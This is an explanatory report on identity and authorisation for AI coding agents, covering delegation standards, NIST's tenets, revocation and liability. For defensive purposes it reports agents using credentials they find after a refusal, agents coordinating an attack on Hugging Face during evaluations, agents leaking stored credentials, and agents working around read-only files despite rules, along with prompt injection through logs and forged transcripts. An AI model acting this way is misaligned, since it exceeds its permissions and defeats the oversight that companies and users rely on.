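Longer delegation chains are harder to manage. Under RFC 8693, a service must base its decision on the current actor and treat the earlier ones as information only. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a blog post from the access-control vendor Permit.io, considers one-step delegation comparatively manageable with existing OAuth patterns. Problems arise when agent A calls agent B, which calls service C. Service C often receives B's credential without the user's original limits, unless the system was designed to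 pass them along. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* adds that an agent may act for several people within a single task, which a token with one `sub` field doesn't describe well.

### What the other standards add

Token exchange leaves several problems open, such as how the agent program proves what it is in step 2. Other standards address them:

| Standard | What it adds | Status |
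|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Proof of which program is running | In use. Its host, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, gave it its top maturity level in 2022 |
| WIMSE | The same kind of proof across different organisations' systems | Emerging |
| DPoP | Tokens that are useless without a matching key | Published in 2023 as RFC 9449 |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Permission for a particular action on a particular object | Published in 2023 as RFC 9396 |
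| Transaction tokens | The original user and limits, carried through a chain of services | In development |
| Identity Assertion grant | Central control over which agents connect to outside services | Emerging |
| SCIM | Automatic creation and removal of accounts | Published in 2015 as RFCs 7643 and 7644 |

The statuses of the three unfinished standards come from NIST's August post. Even after a standard is published, the products that Alice's company uses may not support it.

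**SPIFFE and WIMSE.** In SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a service on the machine checks the process that requests an identity against entries that administrators made in advance, for example by comparing its user account and a hash of its program file. If they match, the process receives a short-lived certificate or token that names it, so nobody has to store a password for the agent. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is an IETF effort to make such identities work between systems that different administrators run.

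This proof covers which program is running, not how it behaves, so an agent that follows a planted instruction still passes. The proof also doesn't automatically extend to the commands the agent starts, since `git`, for example, is a different program with a different hash. The agent program has to give `git` the delegated token.

**DPoP** (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) protects against the use of stolen tokens. The agent program creates a pair of keys, and the token service puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With every request, the program sends a short statement of the request's address and method, signed with the private key. The repository compares the public key with the fingerprint. Someone who copies the token out of a log file can't sign the statement without the private key, so the token is no longer a bearer token.

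The protection is weaker if the private key is stored in a file next to the token, because a thief can take both. Keeping the key in the laptop's hardware prevents copying, but malicious software running as Alice could still have the hardware sign requests. DPoP would probably have stopped the PocketOS agent from using the token it found in an unrelated file, unless the agent could also reach the key.

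**Rich Authorization Requests** replace a one-word scope with a structured description of the permission requested. Instead of `repo:push`, the agent could request permission to push to the branch `fix-staging-test` in one repository. NIST says the standard arose from concerns about static, coarse-grained scopes. A provider such as Railway could use it to offer a token that can only add and remove domains.

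Somebody still has to decide which permissions the agent needs, and with a job like "fix the failing test" nobody knows at the start. The agent could request each permission as it goes, but if Alice has to approve each one, she is back to clicking through prompts.

**Transaction tokens** address long chains of services. Alice's push might trigger a build service, which calls a deployment service. Each service normally calls the next under its own account, so the deployment service gets no record that an agent started the process. With transaction tokens, the company's systems swap the incoming token for a very short-lived one that records Alice, the agent and the purpose, and each service passes the new token along. The deployment service could then refuse a production release if the request began with an agent that Alice had limited to staging.

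**The Identity Assertion grant** covers services that other companies run. Today, when Alice connects her agent to an outside issue tracker, she clicks "allow" on the tracker's page, and her company may never learn of the connection. Under the grant, the agent program presents Alice's login to her company's login system, which decides whether this agent may use this tracker. If so, it issues a signed statement addressed to the tracker, which the tracker exchanges for one of its own tokens. A company like Elastic, which found more than 300 MCP servers in use, would then have one place to allow or refuse those that support the grant.

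**SCIM** (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) lets a company's login system create, change and disable accounts in other services. When Alice leaves, SCIM can close her repository account the same day, and it could close an agent's account the same way. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* lists SCIM among the standards NIST is considering for its agent project. SCIM's core definitions cover users and groups but not agents, so a company would have to enter the agent as a kind of user or add an extension.

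In September 2026, NIST (2026) also finalised general guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing identity and access tokens to attackers. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, an opinion piece, describes the guidelines as emphasising token verification, lifecycle controls, secure design and continuous monitoring.

### Registering an agent and switching it off

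The token service can recognise Alice's agent in step 4 only if the company has registered it. Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* (2026) recommends recording an owner, a purpose, a limited scope of access and a planned lifecycle for every agent. Temporary agents should expire automatically, and long-lived ones should keep their access only if it is regularly justified.

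A developer can create, modify or delete an agent inside an application without involving any central system, as Pankit Desai of the security company Sequretek points out in PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents*. Companies may have no consistent record of those events.

A company first has to decide what counts as one agent. Booth and colleagues asked the public which details are essential for identifying an agent. If the company registers Claude Code as a single agent, disabling that entry stops the agent for every developer. If it registers each session, the register fills up quickly, because developers start their agents several times a day. Registering each installation, such as Claude Code on Alice's laptop, is probably the most practical choice. The company can then disable only her agent, and the tokens can carry a session ID for the log.

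Registers also go out of date. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports on work by the Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity. Its list of risks includes identities left behind by retired agents, unused credentials that attackers can exploit, and "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities change but its permissions don't. Coding agents are prone to drift because vendors update them often. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, Claude Code could do more without a person's decision, but no company's register would have changed.

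Disabling the registration stops the token service from issuing new tokens. Tokens it has already issued may still work, because the repository can verify a signed token without contacting the token service, so Alice's agent could keep pushing for up to ten minutes. Cancelling Alice's own session doesn't necessarily help, since RFC 8693 doesn't tie the validity of the agent's token to that of the token it came from.

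Help Net Security calls for companies to be able to revoke permissions in real time. This requires the repository to check each token with the token service on every request, so nobody can push while the service is down. Even real-time revocation would have been too slow to save the PocketOS database, so it is mainly useful against stolen tokens and forgotten agents.

### NIST's ten tenets

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) started its project on agent identity earlier in the technology's development than usual. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said at a conference that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when such work begins, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. The February concept paper drew about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages attached. More respondents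 wanted to adapt existing standards than to replace them.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October 2026, sets out ten tenets for both company and consumer agents. NIST's recent pages use "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI", because an executive order in September required federal agencies to change the term.

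Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* groups the requirements in a way that allows a comparison with Alice's delegated agent:

| What the tenets require | Does the token exchange provide it? |
|---|---|
| Every agent has an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for | Yes at the repository, but not on the laptop |
| Someone can trace the agent to whoever launched it | Yes, through the `sub` field |
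| Access is minimal, temporary and revocable | Yes for the token, but not for other credentials on the laptop |
| People step in when the stakes rise | No. The repository or the agent program has to arrange this |
| What the agent may do is separate from what it decides to try | Yes. The repository decides, whatever the model concludes |
| A tamper-evident record exists that the agent cannot alter | Partly. The repository's log is out of its reach, but the local transcript may not be |

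The tenets are meant to work together. Stopping a confused deputy, for instance, takes delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions, in which the same request always gets the same answer. If a planted log entry leads Alice's agent to attack production, the service refuses because the agent's token doesn't cover production. An AI model that reviews requests, like those in Claude Code and Codex, can't meet the requirement for deterministic decisions because its answers may vary, so under the tenets it could add protection but couldn't replace the service's own check.

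NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, and part of the project is to close that gap. The NCCoE will build demonstrations for companies and for consumers. According to FedScoop, it outlined one in September for DevSecOps, the practice of building security checks into software development and release. This is close to Alice's situation. The project will end with a practice guide in NIST's SP 1800 series, with example implementations, architectures and lessons from lab work with commercial products.

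NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". NCCoE has published a summary of the responses and an online resource hub, and now takes feedback continuously. Hogan Lovells notes that the project does not currently cover outside agents from untrusted sources, although a later phase may include them.

### Remote agents and local ones

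Some cloud agents, such as GitHub's coding agent, already use delegation. GitHub didn't have to wait for a common standard because it runs the agent, the repository and the log. According to its 2025 documentation, the person who assigned a task also couldn't give the required approval for the agent's pull request, which ruled out the simplest way for one developer to be both author and reviewer.

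Running remotely doesn't give an agent a separate identity by itself, since Claude Code's cloud sessions still act with Alice's GitHub permissions.

A local agent is harder to separate, because only some of what it does goes through a service that reads tokens. Alice's agent did four things on the morning in question:

| Action | Could the agent do it under its own identity? |
|---|---|
| Read the file with the deployment token | Not through a token. The kernel checks user IDs, so the agent would need its own account on the laptop |
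| List the staging databases | Yes, if the cloud provider exchanges the company's token for temporary credentials in a role made for the agent |
| Open an SSH session on the staging server | Yes, but by other means. The company could issue a short-lived SSH certificate with a label that the server logs |
| Push a commit | Yes, as in the exchange above |

Microsoft and Okta, which both sell company login systems, offer products that give agents entries in the company directory. An entry alone doesn't change the account that a local agent's commands run under, so the agent program or something around it has to sign in with the new identity.

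According to Biometric Update's *Identity control plane emerges as next battleground for AI agents*, Ping Identity, a competitor, designed its product to give coding agents and other desktop agents temporary access to company systems, keep the secrets from them, and attribute code commits to them. This is the vendor's description, not a test result. The product can also only control access that goes through it, which wouldn't include an SSH key that Alice already has on her laptop.

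### When Alice's credentials are still within reach

Suppose the company has set up everything described so far but left Alice's laptop as it was. The agent tries to merge its commit, and the repository refuses because the token doesn't allow merging. The model receives the refusal as command output and may stop and tell Alice, or look for another way. Git on her laptop can also connect with her SSH key, so the agent can merge the change locally and push it to the main branch over SSH. If Alice's account is allowed to push there, the repository accepts the change and logs her name with no actor.

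This log entry is more misleading than it would have been before agents had their own identities, because an analyst who knows that the company's agents sign in as themselves will reasonably assume that an entry without an agent's name was Alice's own work.

If the agent can read Alice's session token, it can also try to exchange that token without identifying itself. The exchange in step 3 should therefore happen in a program the agent can't control, such as a broker running under another account or on a company server. The broker keeps Alice's login and gives the agent only the delegated token.

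Agents do use credentials they find. Biometric Update's report on Kantara describes an incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during cybersecurity evaluations. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had set up a communication channel, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They found working Hugging Face credentials, shared access information and exploited software flaws. Giving each agent its own identity would have helped investigators tell them apart, but Hugging Face's systems would still have accepted a working credential from any of them.

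Agents can also give credentials away. SC Media's *Phishing the agent* describes tests by Okta's researchers on agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. One agent, asked only to fill in a form for a fictitious business, typed all its stored credentials, including passwords, API keys and a GitHub token, into a visible field. Another handed over a token that could be used to obtain new ones and only then warned that someone should revoke it. These weren't coding agents on company laptops, but the results show why the article recommends not giving an agent the credential in the first place. A leaked delegated token would do less damage than a leaked password, especially with DPoP.

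A company has several ways to put Alice's credentials out of reach:

- **Move the agent.** It can run in a container, a virtual machine or a separate account that holds none of her keys. Alice then has to share the project with it and give it a way to reach the broker.
- **Require her presence.** A hardware key that needs a touch for each use stops the agent from using it silently. The agent can still trigger the request, and Alice may touch the key out of habit.
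- **Change what the services accept.** The repository could turn off SSH pushes and accept only tokens from the broker. This closes the route for every program on the laptop, including scripts that Alice relies on.

The last option is the only one that doesn't depend on how each laptop is set up, but the company can apply it only to services it controls or whose settings allow it.

The order of the work also matters. Removing Alice's credentials from the agent's reach gives a company most of the protection, even if the agent has no identity yet, because the agent has less to misuse. If the company creates the identity first, it gets accurate records of the agent's ordinary work, as long as the agent uses its own token. Those records help with reviewing commits and counting agents, but they won't reliably cover the cases an investigator cares about most, in which the agent was blocked and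 found another way.

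## Is a coding agent a new kind of identity?

Company login systems sort accounts into types, each with its own rules. Alice has a user account, which her employer opened when she joined and will close when she leaves. The nightly backup job has a service account. This is one type of non-human identity, the industry's term for an identity that belongs to software. Several security vendors want a new account type for AI agents. Critics say that agents fit the existing types, or that companies should rely on something other than identity to make agents safe.

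Alice's company can give her agent its own identity without creating a new type of identity. It could register the agent as a service account, with its own credentials, permissions and log entries. Writers on the subject often conflate the two ideas, so a good argument for giving agents separate identities can look like an argument for a new type.

### The argument for a new category

Companies give employees broad permissions because employees have judgment and can be fired for abusing their access. A service account can have narrow permissions because its program does the same work every night. A coding agent that runs with an employee's access lacks the employee's judgment, and nobody can list in advance what permissions it will need.

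Token Security's *A Year of Protecting Claude Code* (2026) applies this reasoning to coding agents. The company, which sells identity security for agents, calls them a new category because they "run with your privileges and can make decisions at machine speed". It argues that solving prompt injection would not remove the main risk, because the agent could still do whatever the developer can. It says security teams should be able to trace which agent used which credentials, on which device, to reach which data, and for whom.

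Omdia analyst Todd Thiemann gives a more technical reason in TechTarget. Service accounts are mostly deterministic, while an agent may respond to the same input in different ways. A slight majority of the identity leaders in Omdia's survey also put agents in their own category, and Thiemann expects that share to grow.

Microsoft has built the category into Entra, its company login system, as a type of account called an agent identity. Microsoft advises against giving agents ordinary user accounts because, it says, access policies written for people don't apply correctly to agents, its detection of risky accounts works less well, and automated reviews can remove an agent's access by mistake. Probably the best practical reason for a separate type is that it helps administrators keep agents out of the most critical security roles. Without it, they would have to maintain a list of every account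 that belongs to an agent.

Microsoft also argues that application accounts suit long-lived software with a known owner, whereas an agent may exist for minutes. This argument is weaker, because companies already run containers that last only minutes, and SPIFFE can give those containers short-lived identities.

### The argument that the failures are old

Amazon made this argument about Kiro when it attributed the December service interruption to a misconfigured role, which it called "the same issue that could occur with any developer tool" or by hand. Amazon had a product to defend, but some outsiders also saw access as the problem. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, says in TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, "AI or not, that likely shouldn't have that much access without peer review."

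*7 Claude Tag Security Risks* (Borah, 2026), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, makes a more careful version of the argument. It examines an Anthropic agent that works in shared Slack channels under its own identity, and recommends least privilege, named owners and a check on each sensitive action. Borah concludes, "This applies known controls to a new kind of actor, not a new category."

TechRadar's *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, by the marketing chief of the security company Mimecast, treats agents as an insider risk. The risk an agent poses depends on which employee uses it, because employees have different access. The article compares three incidents in which models got out of test environments. OpenAI's models found a new way out, while the models at Anthropic and Meta used an opening left by people who misconfigured the environment. Three cases are too few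 to show which kind is more common, but most companies can probably do more about the second kind.

Standards work has moved in the same direction. Lombardo, who works at AWS but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Assembly Required* that an agent is a workload, the usual term for a running program with its own identity. He also argues that the industry has an "assembly gap" rather than a standards gap. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and four colleagues (2026), combines existing standards, such as SPIFFE and OAuth, into one model for agents. According to its IETF page, the WIMSE working group has adopted the draft. The group will now develop it, and it may still change a great deal before it becomes a standard.

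We can test this argument by replacing the agent with a careless contractor who has borrowed Alice's laptop. Narrower credentials at Amazon and PocketOS would have stopped either one. But if the contractor read a staging log that contained an instruction to send out token files, they would be unlikely to follow it.

### NIST holds parts of both views

NIST calls many of the problems "not new", but in the same post it asks companies to treat agents as "first-class entities" with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to whoever operates them. It also says agents create "novel" challenges, because they can try several routes to a goal in ways nobody predicted.

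These statements fit together if an agent needs its own identity but can get one from existing standards. NIST doesn't settle whether that identity should be a separate type in the company directory. Infosecurity Magazine's *Agentic AI’s Next Breach Will Start in the API Path* argues that agents expose and accelerate familiar failures such as forgotten API keys, but also recommends managing them as "a new class of privileged non-human identity".

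### The argument for looking beyond identity

A reader takes this position in a comment under NIST's post: "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission." The repository's permission check gives the same result whether Alice's agent pushes a correct fix or a test that no longer checks anything.

Peter Vincent, the founder of Outerlimit, which sells a platform for controlling agents, says company security has long assumed that if an identity can be trusted, so can its actions. That assumption relies on employees understanding context and recognising when something is inappropriate. Vincent argues that it fails for agents, so a company has to check each action against its own policy. The model's provider can't do that for every customer, since an action that is harmless at a software company may break the rules at a bank. The SC Media commentary *AI agents have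 broken the security perimeter* similarly recommends placing the check where the agent makes each tool call.

This is correct about permissions, but it doesn't support all the usual remedies. A sandbox, like a permission, only limits what an agent can reach. The remaining remedy is to review each action, but both human and automatic reviewers miss dangerous ones. A policy for each action also depends on identity. The commentary in SC Media says companies should ask whether certain data should be used "by this agent, for this action", which they can't answer without knowing which agent is making the request.

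People who hold this view still care about permissions. Borah argues that agent identity establishes who acted (attribution) but not who may cause which action (authorisation). In Borah's example, a product manager who can't roll back a software release asks the channel's Slack agent to do it, and the request succeeds because the agent has permission. Borah calls this authorisation laundering, and it is another case of the confused deputy. The remedy is for the system to check the requester's permissions as well as the agent's, as the repository does in the token exchange. According to Borah, Anthropic had announced such a check for Claude Tag but had not shipped it by August 2026.

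### Who gains from a new category

Vendors can sell products for a new category of identity. TechTarget names more than 20 companies that sell or are developing identity security for agents, and discloses that Omdia's analysts have business relationships with technology vendors. Token Security's article ends by offering a demonstration. Microsoft requires a paid licence for its agent identities, and further licences for some security features. According to the article in TechRadar, companies find it easier to fund something new "than to admit the old thing was never finished".

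The other positions also come from vendors. Mimecast sells protection against insider risk, Outerlimit sells policy checks, and Borah works for Akto, which sells security for agents. These interests are a reason to check each claim against evidence that the seller didn't produce. By that standard, Microsoft's point about writing rules for all agents is still good, because an administrator can see whether such rules help. Omdia's slight majority is weak support because it reflects opinions in a market where vendors have been promoting the category.

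### Should an agent ever hold the user's full permissions?

There is a reasonable case for giving a coding agent full permissions. Alice can already do everything her agent can, nobody knows in advance which permissions a job will need, and restrictions break tools such as SSH and Docker. For a developer working on a hobby project with no production access, the extra risk may be small.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested what agents do with access nobody meant them to use. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had an AI model play the user and supply the tool results from that point. They ran the continuations with DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3. In one scenario, a service rejected the agent's own credential while a colleague's valid credential was available nearby. The agents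 used the colleague's credential in one to six sessions out of 100, depending on the model.

Those rates apply only after a rejection, so they don't describe ordinary sessions. They may also be too low, because in some sessions the agent never came across the credential. They do show that some models will occasionally act under another person's name to finish a routine job, even when nobody is attacking them. This weakens the argument for full permissions, because Alice could have used the colleague's credential too but would probably have known not to.

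It is harder to establish whether restrictions are worthwhile. Incident reports are not enough to determine this, because they leave out the sessions in which full permissions did no harm. A company could give one group of developers agents with full permissions and another group agents with reduced permissions, then compare incidents and lost time. If the restricted group lost hours every week and had no fewer incidents, the case for full permissions would be much stronger.

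The answer also depends on what the account can reach. An agent with full administrator rights inside a disposable virtual machine may be safer than one with ordinary user rights on a laptop that holds production keys. When an agent can reach production or customers' data, the evidence from Kiro and PocketOS is strong enough to reject full permissions as a default.

### Can anyone tell the agent from the user on one machine?

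Token Security thinks it will stay unclear whether a user or an agent took an action unless companies treat agents as identities. People who see agents as ordinary software can reply that scripts have always been just as hard to tell from their users. Both are partly right, because whether an agent counts as a separate identity depends on which system is identifying it.

Endpoint software on Alice's laptop can often distinguish the agent from Alice, but the staging server usually can't. The same problem arises in public code. Claude Code commits under the developer's account, so researchers recognise its work in a dataset of GitHub pull requests by a line in its commit messages. *AgenTag* (2026) found that an agent was involved in at least 5% of the pull requests labelled as human in the dataset.

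The agent's own records may not settle the matter either. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI all accepted a forged entry in a saved session and, when the session resumed, passed it to the model as a message from the user. An investigator relying on such a transcript could wrongly conclude that Alice gave an order.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for agents to have verifiable identifiers and time-limited credentials that they can't transfer to anyone else. Alice's laptop doesn't meet this standard, because an agent that can read an SSH key file without a passphrase can also copy the key to someone else.

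A blind test would help a company decide whether attribution alone justifies giving agents a separate identity. The company could record a week of mixed work by people and agents, remove the labels showing who ran each command, and ask analysts to fill them in. If they could identify nearly all of them from endpoint records and agent telemetry, including for commands the agent ran after a refusal, the case for a separate identity would depend on limiting and revoking access. If their mistakes clustered around refusals, the company would have a strong reason to move the agent to its own account, where the kernel could record its commands separately from a person's.

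### Does unpredictable behaviour need different rules or tighter ones?

For access control, the important fact about a coding agent is that nobody can list its actions beforehand. Determinism doesn't separate agents well from other identities, because people also respond to the same request in different ways, and companies have managed their access for decades. An agent that always gave the same output for the same input would be no easier to manage if nobody could foresee its inputs, such as an instruction hidden in a log.

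Tightening existing rules, such as by issuing short-lived, narrow tokens through the token exchange, addresses much of the problem. In support, Li and colleagues argue that several well-known attacks on agents are old attacks that exploit a missing protection. For example, exhausting an agent's model usage budget is denial of service on a system that sets no limits.

They also list five problems for which no operating-system defence carries over directly. One is that errors reach an agent as text, so whoever writes an error message can influence what the agent does next. A backup program that gets an "access denied" code stops or retries, as its programmer decided, whereas Alice's agent reads the message and may look for another way in.

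Lombardo concedes a gap as well. Existing standards handle approval before a task starts better than approval in the middle of one. A new draft by other specialists addresses this, and for Alice's agent it would work roughly as follows:

1. The agent asks the repository to merge its commit.
2. The repository refuses for now and returns a signed challenge that describes the operation.
3. The agent passes the challenge to a separate program, which presents it to the company's token service.
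4. The token service asks Alice for her approval and, if she agrees, issues a token for that one merge.

The draft reuses parts of OAuth, so it can be seen as either a different rule or a stricter one. Either way, the service decides when to stop the agent, and the agent can't skip that step.

Changes of model are a better argument for giving agents different rules. Lim and Neo also tested what agents do when a task seems to require editing a read-only file. Without further guidance, all three models worked around the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. When the project's instructions prohibited this, two of the models stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still did it in 13 sessions.

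The same permissions and rule therefore carry different risks with different models. A register that lists only "Claude Code on Alice's laptop" would not show a change of model, and neither would a hash of the program file, because the model runs on the provider's servers. The Singapore Consensus recommends verifying an agent again when its underlying model changes. Companies also retest ordinary software after an update, but they usually control when the update happens.

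Which side is right could depend on what kind of harm remains once the basic controls are in place. If companies gave agents narrow, short-lived credentials and the remaining incidents were mostly leaks and forgotten accounts, tighter rules would be enough. If agents kept doing damage within permissions that administrators had reviewed and still thought correct, companies would need rules that depend on the context of each action.

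### Who answers for the harm?

The agent itself is not responsible under any of the three positions. They differ in how they divide responsibility among the person who started the agent, that person's employer, the company that made the agent and the service that accepted the agent's request.

California Civil Code section 1714.46 bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or foreseeability and present evidence that someone else was at fault.

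According to a 2025 letter from the University of San Diego, the reasoning behind the bill is that AI has no insurance or bank account. If companies could blame it, injured people would have nobody to collect damages from, and developers would have less reason to be careful. The law firm Baker Botts thinks the defence was always doubtful and that the statute states what courts would probably have decided without it.

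If a car-rental business in California sued over bookings lost in an incident like the one at PocketOS, the software company, the maker of the code editor and the model's provider could not avoid liability by arguing that the agent had acted on its own. Each could still blame the others, or the cloud provider whose token allowed the deletion. The statute doesn't specify how much each should pay, and their contracts might limit the amount.

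The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has considered who acts when an agent uses a website. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon from a customer's account. Its suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and Amazon objected that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent. A district court barred the assistant from Amazon's site in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

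Perplexity's assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. The customer's computer then communicates with Amazon, so the court found that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's systems. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

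A local coding agent works similarly, because the model runs on the provider's servers while the commands run on Alice's laptop. By the same reasoning, Alice would be the one who accessed the staging server, which matches the server's log. An agent that connects from its provider's servers is a harder case. Cooley notes that direct communication with the website, or greater control by the AI company, might change the result.

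The ruling is also narrow. It came at an early stage of the case, covers only the federal anti-hacking law and its Californian counterpart, and leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the part of civil law that deals with harm to others. The law firm ZwillGen stresses that the court did not set up a general framework for liability. The ruling may also leave users more exposed, and Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and publishes the blog on which McCarthy wrote, asks whether Amazon could now pursue them instead.

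Inside a company, giving an agent a separate identity can make responsibility clearer or less clear. Microsoft lets a company name a human sponsor for each agent identity, who is accountable for decisions about its lifecycle and access. That is a sensible division for Alice's agent, since the sponsor could answer for an overly broad role and Alice for the task she set. But Borah warns that when an agent signs in as itself, the connected systems may log only the agent, so investigators have to check a separate record to find who made the request. That would make it harder to hold Alice responsible than if the log named only her.

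The division of responsibility between employers and the makers of agents should depend partly on what causes harm. The employer is usually best placed to prevent harm that depends mostly on permissions, but more of the responsibility belongs to the maker if harm varies widely between models with the same permissions. Lim and Neo found some support for each case. Across their scenarios, the situation affected how far an agent overstepped more than the choice of model did, but once they added an explicit rule, the outcome depended on the model. A company could fairly complain to the maker of a model that ignored such a rule, although the company would still have chosen to rely on a written rule instead of an enforced limit.
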